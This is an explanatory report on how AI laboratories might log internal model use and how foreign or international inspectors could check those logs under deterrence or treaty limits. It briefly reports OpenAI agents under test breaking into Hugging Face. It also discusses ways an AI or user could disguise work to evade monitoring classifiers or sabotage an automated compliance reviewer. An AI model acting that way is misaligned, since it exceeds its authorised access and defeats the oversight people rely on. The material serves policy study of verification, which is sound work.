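# Tamper-evident logs of AI use inside laboratories, and inspectors' access to them

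## Why a rival state would want records of internal AI use

An internal deployment log is a record of how an AI developer uses its own models inside the company: which model ran, when, in how many copies, how much text those copies processed and what work they did. Developers of the most capable systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, use their newest models internally before outsiders see them, partly for research on the next models. This internal use is hard for a foreign government or an international body to check, mostly because they would have to rely on records that the laboratory writes itself, on machines it owns.

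*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The term covers a model the company will release to the public in three months as well as one it never releases.

### Models, agents and tokens

These models are large language models, programs that take in and produce text. They process text in units called tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and a model's token volume is the number of tokens it reads and writes in a given period. A chatbot stops after answering a question, whereas an agent works through a task in repeated steps. Surrounding software gives the model a task, the model writes a command, such as one to run a program or open a file, and the software carries out the command and returns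 the result as text. This cycle repeats until the task ends, using more tokens each time.

A trained model is a file of numbers, so a company can run copies of it at the same time across many chips. An agent instance is one running copy that is using tools to work on a task. A laboratory may run one instance to fix a researcher's bug, or thousands at once on separate experiments, and it can go from one to thousands without hiring anybody.

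*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates what this could mean for AI research. If a single AI did world-class research at 100 times human speed and its owner made 10,000 copies, they would nominally supply the labour of a million researchers. The paper goes on to consider a far smaller overall speed-up of ten, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. The gap between labour and progress matters to anyone reading a log, because counts of instances and tokens measure only effort, and experiments still wait for chips, fail or lead nowhere.

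### Why the work leaves little public trace

Research by people usually leaves public signs, such as job advertisements, papers and eventually a product. Research done by a model inside the company that built it need not leave any, because the resulting code, data and training methods can all stay on the company's servers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop in July 2025 at which an employee of a leading developer described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. People outside the company would have had no reason to notice this work.

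Satellites do little to show how a datacentre is used, because the building looks the same whether its chips are serving customers or running research agents. They may still make undeclared datacentres easy to spot, as Hendrycks and colleagues think.

The public has only fragmentary information about how long AI companies use models privately before release. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release, and that it finished a voice-generating system in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. They also cite an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These cases are old and rest on what companies and their staff chose to disclose. More recently, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relayed a November 2026 Axios report that unreleased models at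 OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones. Axios relied on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, so the size of the gap is hard to determine.

Stix and colleagues give two reasons to expect the gap to persist. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour a developer employs, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on the market. A developer that sells its best model also lets competitors use it to catch up. One company, Safe Superintelligence, has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will not release anything it builds before then.

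Toner and colleagues worry that this could lead to strategic surprise, in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to act in the world. The workshop's participants agreed that this was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was, with some expecting rapid automation and others an early plateau. The report adds that new data may not settle the disagreement, because each camp would interpret the same data through its own assumptions. This limits what a foreign government could learn from any log, but it would still have reason to want one, since the alternative at present is to rely on what companies volunteer.

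Outsiders learn something about internal AI use when it goes wrong, but research that stays within bounds makes no news. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, and other incidents came to light afterwards. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, admitted in November that the Commission had heard of some cases from the press.

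### Deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will prefer to wreck a rival's attempt to be first to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, before it succeeds. Other states would face an opponent they could not match if the rival kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hold that it already describes relations between the AI powers. Attacks could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then to open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply, and finally to physical strikes.

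A threat of this kind works only if the state making it can tell when to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues consider an "intelligence recursion" especially dangerous. They use the term for fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's research with AI assistance. A state trying to detect one would look for a pattern of internal deployment in which many agent instances work on AI research for a long period with little human direction. Toner and colleagues decline to draw a clean line, short of full automation, between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them. A rival would therefore probably have to watch the shift from one to the other over months, which a single stolen snapshot would not show.

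A state cannot deter a recursion it fails to detect, and it may attack a busy consumer service that it mistakes for one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on espionage alone. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. In the inspection they sketch, an AI system would examine code and commands on site and report little more than whether the facility complied. This does not rely on a log of agent activity, but the system could examine last month's commands only if the laboratory had recorded them.

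A rival state may want inspections even if spying is easy now, partly because it may not stay easy. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that one unknown flaw in a phone or in the office chat program is enough to spy on most AI companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for cooperation over competition, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable. Many of the same defences would presumably keep out spies. The rival would then know least about the project when its only remaining response was military, so records that the other side opened by consent would be most valuable at that point. But a state hiding a recursion would have a strong reason to provide false records.

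### An agreed limit or slowdown

States might instead agree to hold back. Each would then want records of the other's AI use because it fears being the only one to comply. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this fear in arguing against a voluntary moratorium. They say that without verification the treaty would be "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They doubt that even verification would be enough, since militaries want the capabilities that a moratorium would rule out. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They think verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate, though they concede that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements need further research and testing.

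Shih and colleagues examine, as one step, how to translate a policy goal into concrete claims that somebody can check. The goal "We will slow down automated AI research" can't be checked as it stands, but "In no month will more than 2,000 agent instances work on AI research" (the figure is invented) can be, if somebody counts the instances. Banning new releases or large training runs would not remove the need to count, because a laboratory could obey both bans and still use its existing model to develop methods for the next one.

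A cap also requires more detailed records than deterrence does. Under MAIM, rough numbers are enough for a rival because the project it fears is large. A party to the hypothetical cap must be able to distinguish 2,000 instances from 3,000 every month, and to distinguish research from everything else the company does with the same model.

No such cap is in force between the United States and China. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that leaders of frontier AI companies called in September 2026 for pacing the development of the most advanced models. That month the US and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither has a means of enforcement or verification. In November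 Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it.

### The inspected party, the inspector and the hard case

Deterrence and agreement both involve an inspected party, the laboratory that runs the machines and writes the log, and an inspector, the foreign, international or independent body that checks it. Technical papers usually call them the prover and the verifier. The inspector starts from a position similar to that of an Australian parliamentary committee at a hearing in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a secondary account of the session, reports that Anthropic told the committee a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions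 with Australian government systems. The finding may well be correct, but it was the company's interpretation of its own records.

As of December 2026, no laboratory or government has announced that foreign or international inspectors may read internal deployment logs. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the European Commission has sent written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The assessors due to work inside OpenAI are private organisations that signed agreements with the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

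An inspector's job is easier when the laboratory may lie but its government wants the truth. The government can search premises, compel staff to testify, prosecute people who falsify records, and pass on what it learns. The job is harder when the laboratory and its government cooperate to deceive, because the inspector then has to check both, and the government can use its powers to obstruct the inspection. Officials can order employees to keep silent, declare a building secret, and ensure that the electricity supplier and the customs office produce papers that agree with the false log.

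Stix and colleagues mention that AI companies might merge with government projects or come under a soft form of state control, but they don't discuss the consequences. For now, the US and Chinese governments may know too little about their own laboratories to collude with them in detail. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and many of China's most skilled specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models, let alone its internal logs. But the commentary also reports that Beijing has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releases. A treaty would involve governments further, since they would have to answer for what their companies do. A rival cannot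 tell from outside whether a government is colluding with its laboratories, so it has to plan for that possibility.

Anyone who receives such a log needs to know whether it has changed, whether anything is missing, and whether each entry was true when the laboratory wrote it. Suppose a laboratory ran 5,000 agent instances on AI research in March. If it recorded them all and then cut the figure to 500 in May, the log would lack integrity, the property that entries have not changed since the laboratory committed to them. If it recorded 500 in March and left out 4,500 that ran in a second building, the log would lack completeness. If it recorded all 5,000 immediately but described their work as customer support, the log would lack accuracy at entry. Cryptography is good at exposing the change made in May but, on its own, does little about the other two failures, which don't always involve dishonesty.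 Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing, Diário de Notícias reports, and a laboratory in that position can write an incomplete log in good faith.

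## What an internal deployment log would record

Even a complete, accurate and unaltered log could leave a rival unsure what it shows, because the laboratory and the inspector may define "an agent" or "AI research" differently. Anthropic acknowledges that developers lack standard methods for measuring such things, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Two governments would therefore have to agree on definitions before either could check the other's numbers.

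A natural unit for the log is the session, a stretch of work by one agent instance on one task. An entry might record that a certain version of an internal model ran from 14:05 to 14:45, read and wrote three million tokens, used half a chip-hour (one chip working for half an hour), debugged a training program and received two messages from a researcher. The laboratory could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry to expose later edits, but the terms used in the entry would still need definitions.

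### Which model ran

The model field should identify the exact model weights that produced the output and the version of the agent software that ran the model. A product name is not enough, because a laboratory can keep training a model under the same name. Exact identifiers would let an inspector see when staff switched to a new model and how much of their work ran on models that outsiders cannot use. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants companies to go further and publish how far their internal models outperform their public ones.

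A model's identity does not show how capable it is. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, proposes comparing models across developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text kept out of its training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower values are better. On OpenAI's main test set the value was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8.

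Two laboratories could compare such scores only if they used the same test text, kept it out of training, and corrected for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. Perplexity also measures the results of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Later training can make a model a much better agent, so two models with equal perplexity may differ greatly in their ability to do research.

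### How many agents ran

A count of agent instances can mean the number running at a given moment or the number started during the day, so the log has to record which one is meant. The number of starts per day is the average number running times 24, divided by the average session length in hours. With an average of 30,000 agents running, there would be 720,000 starts a day if sessions average one hour and 90,000 if they average eight.

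A steep rise in the number of agents suggests that a laboratory is giving them more work than its staff could supervise session by session. But the number depends on how the log counts agents started by other agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes current agents that can "delegate hours of work to other agents". If a lead agent divides a job among fifty helpers, an accurate log could show one agent, fifty or fifty-one. A limit on lead agents would encourage the laboratory to use more helpers, and a limit on all instances would encourage it to give the same work to fewer, faster ones. The log should therefore record which instance started which, so that the inspector can count both ways. Neither count would measure how much work each agent does, since an agent that waits all night for an experiment counts the same as one that writes code continuously.

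Training is also hard to tell apart from research. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model attempt practice tasks, and a program scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Thousands of these copies may be using tools at once, and from outside they look just like research agents. A treaty that counted them would treat an ordinary training run as a huge research workforce, but if it left them out, a laboratory could do uncounted research by setting real research problems as practice tasks.

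### Tokens and compute

Token volume depends less on how a laboratory divides up its work. Fifty helpers use roughly as many tokens as one agent would for the whole job, plus some for coordination. Token volume would also show growth in AI use that a staff list would not. OpenAI reports that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that their total usage is rising rapidly.

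However, the total depends heavily on whether it includes text that an agent rereads. At each step, an agent usually rereads the whole record of its session. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the agent reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens over 100 steps, although the finished record is only 100,000 tokens long. Companies can store intermediate results so that rereading takes far less computation than reading new text, which gives them a reason to leave rereading out of the total. One laboratory could therefore report about fifty times as many tokens as another for identical work.

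Tokens per task also change with each model. If a laboratory's agents finish 10,000 tasks a day at three million tokens each, they use 30 billion tokens a day. If the next model needs only one million tokens per task, the same 30 billion will cover 30,000 tasks, and an inspector who watches the total will see no change even though output has tripled. A model that reasons at greater length before acting would raise the total without getting more work done.

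Compute is the amount of calculation the chips perform, which a log can record in arithmetic operations or in hours of use on a named type of chip. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per token for every parameter (trained number) it uses. Processing a trillion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters would take about 2 × 10²³ operations, and a model one-tenth the size would need a tenth of that. Compute therefore accounts for model size, which a token count leaves out.

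In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how a company distributes compute across its research and development (R&D) activities. They expect that automation could shift compute towards internal inference, which means running trained models inside the company. They also suggest tracking the capital share, the percentage of AI R&D spending that goes on compute. This would rise if machines took over work from salaried researchers, but also if the company bought chips for a larger training run.

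An agent may use much less compute than the experiments it starts, since ten lines of code can start an experiment on a thousand chips. IFP suggests that companies report the ratio of compute used for experiments designed by AI to compute used for those designed by people. This ratio is closer to what a rival wants to know, but calculating it requires deciding who designed an experiment that a researcher suggested and an agent worked out in detail.

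### How far people directed the work

The degree of human direction is the extent to which a person chose, specified, supervised or approved a piece of work. Software can record some of this automatically, such as the number of human messages in a session, the time between them and the share of actions that needed approval. These records are easy to misread. One message may contain a day's careful planning, a person may approve an action without considering it, and when one agent instructs another, its message looks like a user's. It also takes judgement to decide whether the agent or the person had the important idea.

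Anthropic attempted that judgement for its own research in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well Anthropic oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. To measure the first, the company created the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that an AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with nobody involved.

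On this scale, Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 task types, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the tasks were done and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

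The index relies on Claude to rate Claude's work. Using a separate judge prevents the system that gathered the evidence from grading it, but two versions of Claude may well share blind spots. Business Today reports that Anthropic itself names the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work as a risk. The index also uses a sample of documents, whereas a log would record each session as it happened. AI that leads a quarter of the work may produce less than a quarter of the progress, because people may still lead the hardest and most valuable tasks.

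Anthropic's figures on oversight are closer to what a log would record. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform alone. Monitoring software checks every action there before it takes effect, and a second system analyses the activity afterwards, so Anthropic already collects much of the data a log would need. The company examined more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the first monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. If the billion covers everything agents did on that platform that month, each running agent averaged about 45 decisions an hour. An inspector could use the same calculation to check whether a log's agent count and decision count are consistent.

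The compute figures cover only one sample week in July. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI R&D that week, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without using many chips. It also expects its numbers to change if developers agree to coordinate their pace.

An outside assessment suggests that a rival should watch more than the top of the automation scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, studied in October 2026 how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes METR's findings. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought that most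 of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Anthropic told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people, with fully autonomous contributions playing a smaller part. A government that watched the log only for an "intelligence recursion", as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term, could have missed a doubling in the pace of progress.

### What the work was for

Every other field depends on the task category, a label from an agreed list for the kind of work done in a session. Without it, the totals would cover everything the company does with AI, including customer support and accounting. Chan and colleagues define AI R&D as the activities involved in developing and improving AI systems. Their definition covers both safety research and work on new capabilities, at every stage from choosing ideas to writing code, running experiments and analysing results.

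At a company that sells AI, much of this work also serves customers. Suppose an agent makes the software that runs the company's models 20% faster. Customers get cheaper answers, and reinforcement learning takes less compute, because models in training spend much of their time producing attempts at tasks. The edit is the same whatever the reason for it, and the company may not know at the time which teams will benefit most.

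The laboratory could classify a session by the team that requested it, but it could then change the totals by moving staff between teams. If it classified sessions by content, an inspector would have to read code or conversations that the company regards as secret to check the labels. Classifying by eventual use comes closest to what a rival is concerned about, but the laboratory often cannot know that use when it writes the entry.

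The following example shows how much the choice matters. The treaty and the figures are invented, except for the total of 30,000 agents, which comes from Anthropic. The treaty allows a laboratory to run at most 15,000 agents on AI research, averaged over a day.

| Work | Average agents running | Agent-hours in the day | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on future models | 9,000 | 216,000 | 216 |
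| Safety research | 1,500 | 36,000 | 36 |
| Software shared by research and products | 7,500 | 180,000 | 360 |
| Customer products | 9,000 | 216,000 | 216 |
| Office work | 3,000 | 72,000 | 36 |
| Total | 30,000 | 720,000 | 864 |

A purpose rule counts a session as AI research if its stated aim is to study or improve a model. Only the first two rows qualify, so the laboratory has 10,500 agents on research (35% of the total, using 29% of the tokens) and is well within the limit. A use rule counts a session as AI research if its output goes into developing AI systems, which adds the shared software. The laboratory then has 18,000 agents on research (60% of the total, using 71% of the tokens). That is 3,000 more than the treaty allows, although none of the laboratory's log entries is false.

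Both rules are defensible. The purpose rule leaves out work that the company would have to do for its customers anyway, and the use rule includes work that speeds up research whatever its original aim. The count also depends on whether the treaty includes helpers started by other agents. If 6,000 of the agents on shared software were helpers, and the treaty counted only lead agents, the use rule would give 12,000 and the laboratory would comply again. Setting the limit as a share of all agents would be worse, because the laboratory could lower the share by adding agents to other work. Under the use rule, another 6,000 agents on office work would reduce research from 60% to 50% of the total.

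Negotiators could settle this in advance by counting all shared software as research. That rule would be simple to apply and would suit a suspicious rival, but companies would resist it because it would also restrict ordinary product work.

### Proposals for wider disclosure

Chan and colleagues list fourteen metrics. Two concern compute, and the others include tests of AI systems on research tasks, staff surveys, software that tracks how researchers spend their time, the number and performance of human researchers, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. None of the fourteen is a plain count of agents or tokens. Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly. For example, a fall in the number of researchers could have many causes, but automation would be a more likely one if internal inference rose at the same time.

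They suggest confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. The metrics they consider most promising for this are the distribution of compute, the capital share, subversion incidents, and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions such as whether to begin a training run. Industry totals could inform domestic policy while protecting each company's secrets. But the totals would help little if a foreign government was worried about one laboratory, because they could hide that laboratory's sudden acceleration.

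IFP recommends disclosure in five categories:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them;
- AI performance on research tasks;
- each company's own automation of R&D;
- its management of the resulting risks, including incidents;
- the documents that describe how its models should behave.

The third category, which overlaps most with a log, covers AI use for research, how compute is divided between kinds of training, other R&D and commercial use, and which tasks staff delegate to AI, including how often people review each type of task or intervene in it. IFP notes that US federal and state law requires very little public disclosure in the first three categories. It wants companies to publish this information voluntarily and opposes a legal mandate for it. It wants Congress to require transparency only about risk management, incidents and model behaviour, and to protect whistleblowers.

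Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Anthropic has urged other developers to regularly publish metrics like its own, using a public method that would allow comparison. A foreign inspector still could not reclassify the underlying sessions from voluntary totals like these. IFP believes that concerns about commercial and geopolitical sensitivity are manageable. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers.

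### Treaty limits and trends

A treaty limit needs a number that both sides would calculate in the same way and that a laboratory could not lower by relabelling or rearranging the same work. Compute comes closest, because dividing a job among more agents barely changes the total, and because it corresponds to physical chips that can be counted. The limit would have to avoid the category of "research", since a laboratory could relabel that work. It could cover all use of models other than serving paying customers, or everything that runs on a named set of chips. The parties would need to watch for sham customers and revise the limit as models accomplished more with each operation.

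The model field could support a yes-or-no rule, such as a ban on agent work by any model that the laboratory has not declared. The human direction field could too, if the treaty specified permissions instead of a level of automation. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep lists of which actions AI systems may take, and with how much human approval. A treaty might then bar agents from starting a training run on more than 1,000 chips (again an invented figure) until a named person has approved it. Inspectors could check for unapproved runs more easily than they could enforce a 30% limit on AI-led work, because a laboratory rated at 31% would dispute the ratings.

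States could try to limit the pace of progress rather than the effort that goes into it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises a threshold of this kind in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. A deployment log would not record that rate of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, reads the public report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a filing that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

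Agent counts, token volumes and automation indices are better for tracking a trend within one laboratory, if the laboratory keeps its definitions fixed and notes every change of model. Borderline cases are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, even if the true figure for August could be 22% or 30%. A treaty could give the inspector the right to examine a sample of sessions after a jump of that size, without treating the jump itself as a breach.

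## Who would inspect, and what access has been proposed

If two governments agree that a laboratory may run at most 15,000 agent instances on AI research, and agree on what counts as research, someone still has to read the laboratory's log. How much a rival learns from this depends on who the inspectors work for and what else they may ask to see.

### Four kinds of access

A declaration is a statement that the laboratory compiles itself and sends to the inspector. It might give only the average number of research agents in September, such as 10,500. A declaration takes little work and reveals few secrets, but the inspector can't tell whether the figure is true without seeing the sessions behind it. It does commit the laboratory to a claim that a defector or a later inspection could contradict.

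In an audit of selected records, the inspector reads some of the entries behind the total. The value of the audit depends heavily on who picks them. If a laboratory has labelled 1% of its sessions wrongly and the inspector draws 200 at random, the chance of drawing at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the laboratory picks the sessions, the chance may be zero. The calculation assumes that the inspector would recognise a wrong label, but to do so the inspector may also need to see material outside the log entry, such as the agent's instructions or the code it wrote. The calculation also covers only the sessions that the laboratory logged.

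An on-site inspection adds the right to ask for more evidence. If a sampled session shows an agent starting fifty helpers but the log lists only thirty-eight, an auditor can note the gap. An on-site inspector can also ask for the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips, then for the team's messages from that afternoon, and can question the engineer who was on duty. The right to follow a lead matters more than the location, so someone who sits in the laboratory's office but may open only a prepared folder is still carrying out an audit.

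Under continuous monitoring, the inspector receives records as the work happens, through resident staff, a live data feed or software that reads every session. The laboratory then has hours instead of months to make a false account consistent, and the inspector can respond to a surge while it is happening. But with 30,000 agents running at once, as on Anthropic's main internal platform, software would have to do nearly all the reading, and both the laboratory and the inspector would have to trust it.

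### Whose inspectors

A domestic inspector may be a regulator or a private evaluator invited by the company. A regulator can go to court if the company refuses to cooperate, and the domestic public may accept its findings. A rival state would not accept them when the government itself is under inspection, because the regulator is part of that government.

If a rival government sends its own inspectors, its leaders will believe their reports, but the host will suspect them of spying. An international body, modeled on the agencies that check the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, would employ people from several countries, and the host might admit them more readily. But some of the staff may stay loyal to their own governments, and each government would have to accept findings by people it does not control. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) gives the example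 of a technical body whose staff come from certain signatory countries, but leaves its design open as a political matter. He notes that the choice affects both the political prospects of an inspection scheme and its security risks.

### Proposals for foreign and international inspection

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed inspections of AI developers among the ways to verify an AI treaty. More recent proposals differ mainly in how far they rely on laboratories' own records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, relies on them heavily. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban on some kinds of AI research, and several involve reading records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, treats the laboratory's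 account as a claim to test by other means.

| Source | Mechanism | Who inspects | What they read | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | Whole-laboratory inspection | American and Chinese inspectors | Messages, worklogs, code, data on chip use | At the laboratory, with read-only access |
| Scher | Recordkeeping and disclosure on request | Staff of a treaty body | Meeting notes, code changes, computing jobs | Wherever the inspector works, once the laboratory has submitted them |
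| Scher | Inference monitoring | Software, with people reviewing difficult cases | Prompts, tool use, model outputs | Wherever the model runs |
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers of verification | States that are party to an agreement | Declared models, data and code, set against other evidence | Partly on small computer clusters that both sides can secure |

The AI Frontiers commentary appeared in August 2026, a week after more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The commentary argues that these tools already exist. Under its proposal, the US and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading laboratories and datacentres. The inspectors would question employees, examine hardware and have read-only access to most of what the company records. They would see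 about as much as the company's chief information security officer but could not operate anything.

Inspectors might begin with the jobs that use the most compute and ask whether those jobs serve capabilities research. AI Frontiers would also have them limit how long agents work unattended, watch how much compute goes to internal inference, and prevent AI systems from starting training runs. Presumably they would do this by reporting breaches, since they could change nothing themselves. The commentary claims that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments and computing jobs, so giving inspectors access would be technically simple, requiring little more than connecting these systems and granting permissions.

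AI Frontiers acknowledges that inspections would reveal laboratories' secrets to a rival's auditors, but argues that states can steal most of those secrets anyway. It also accepts that inspectors in known laboratories would not detect a hidden one. To find hidden projects, it proposes requiring chip producers to hand over their production and sales records and comparing these with the compute that visible projects declare. It would also use satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution.

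The commentary's main precedent is American and Russian inspectors counting nuclear warheads at each other's bases. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those inspectors can see the warheads themselves, whereas worklogs are the host's description of past events.

Scher puts less weight on records. In an informal ranking by cost and benefit, he places recordkeeping tenth of twelve mechanisms for organisations that have declared themselves. Recordkeeping would require a laboratory to document its important activities in a form that others can audit, and to hand over selected parts when inspectors ask. He expects this to be easier and more acceptable than resident auditors but to give weaker evidence. Inspectors could check the records against outputs they can verify, such as products the laboratory releases, but with internal deployment there may be no product to compare.

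Automated code review comes first in that ranking. An AI system would read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents and pass on only findings about compliance, for example that a program implements a new training method. Outsiders would need a way to confirm that every required review happened, that nobody had tricked the reviewing system, and that the system was not sabotaging the check. Resident auditors come second. They have a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

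Some of Scher's other mechanisms are forms of declaration. Five or more employees from different divisions might periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is active or planned. This would require few resources but, he says, would be useless against a highly competent adversary. Laboratories might also register research plans in advance. This would mainly prevent accidental breaches, but a laboratory that evaded registration would also struggle to claim afterwards that it had misunderstood the rules.

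Inference monitoring is the proposal closest to continuous reading of the internal deployment log. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, would examine every prompt, tool call and output for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already screen their models' traffic for prohibited uses. Scher thinks they could add AI research to the list with little difficulty, but would find it much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything. A user or a model might disguise the work to get it past the classifier. The method would also miss work on any chips outside the scheme. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, nearly all the relevant clusters would have to be included.

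Scher refers readers to earlier work on methods for establishing what declared chips are doing, including a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues and his own 2024 report with Thiergart. The agreement he has in mind would require showing, for instance, that chips are running existing models and not training large new ones. He counts these methods among those that need the most research before anyone can use them.

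Scher considers secret datacentres the hardest problem. He cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common AI chip. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the state of the art would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

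According to Baker and colleagues, states must check both that declared uses of compute are what the laboratory claims and that there are no undeclared uses. Their working paper describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If fully built, each layer could verify compliance without the other five. In this scheme, a laboratory's own log would count only as a declaration, which Baker and colleagues define as self-reported.

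According to the proposal itself, states could probably circumvent the layers that use chips and external devices until research has made substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews are available sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work. The scheme also covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of AI chips in use for several months, so a short burst of agent work might escape it.

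AI Frontiers disagrees with Baker and colleagues mainly about secrecy. Baker and colleagues want methods that let a state check a rival's claims without obtaining its models, data or code, and accept that many of those methods do not exist yet. AI Frontiers would give up much of the secrecy to start now.

### Access at home

Laboratories have already begun to admit domestic outsiders, and the terms give some idea of what they are willing to share and with whom. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They do not have access to customer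 data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the model's internal design). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

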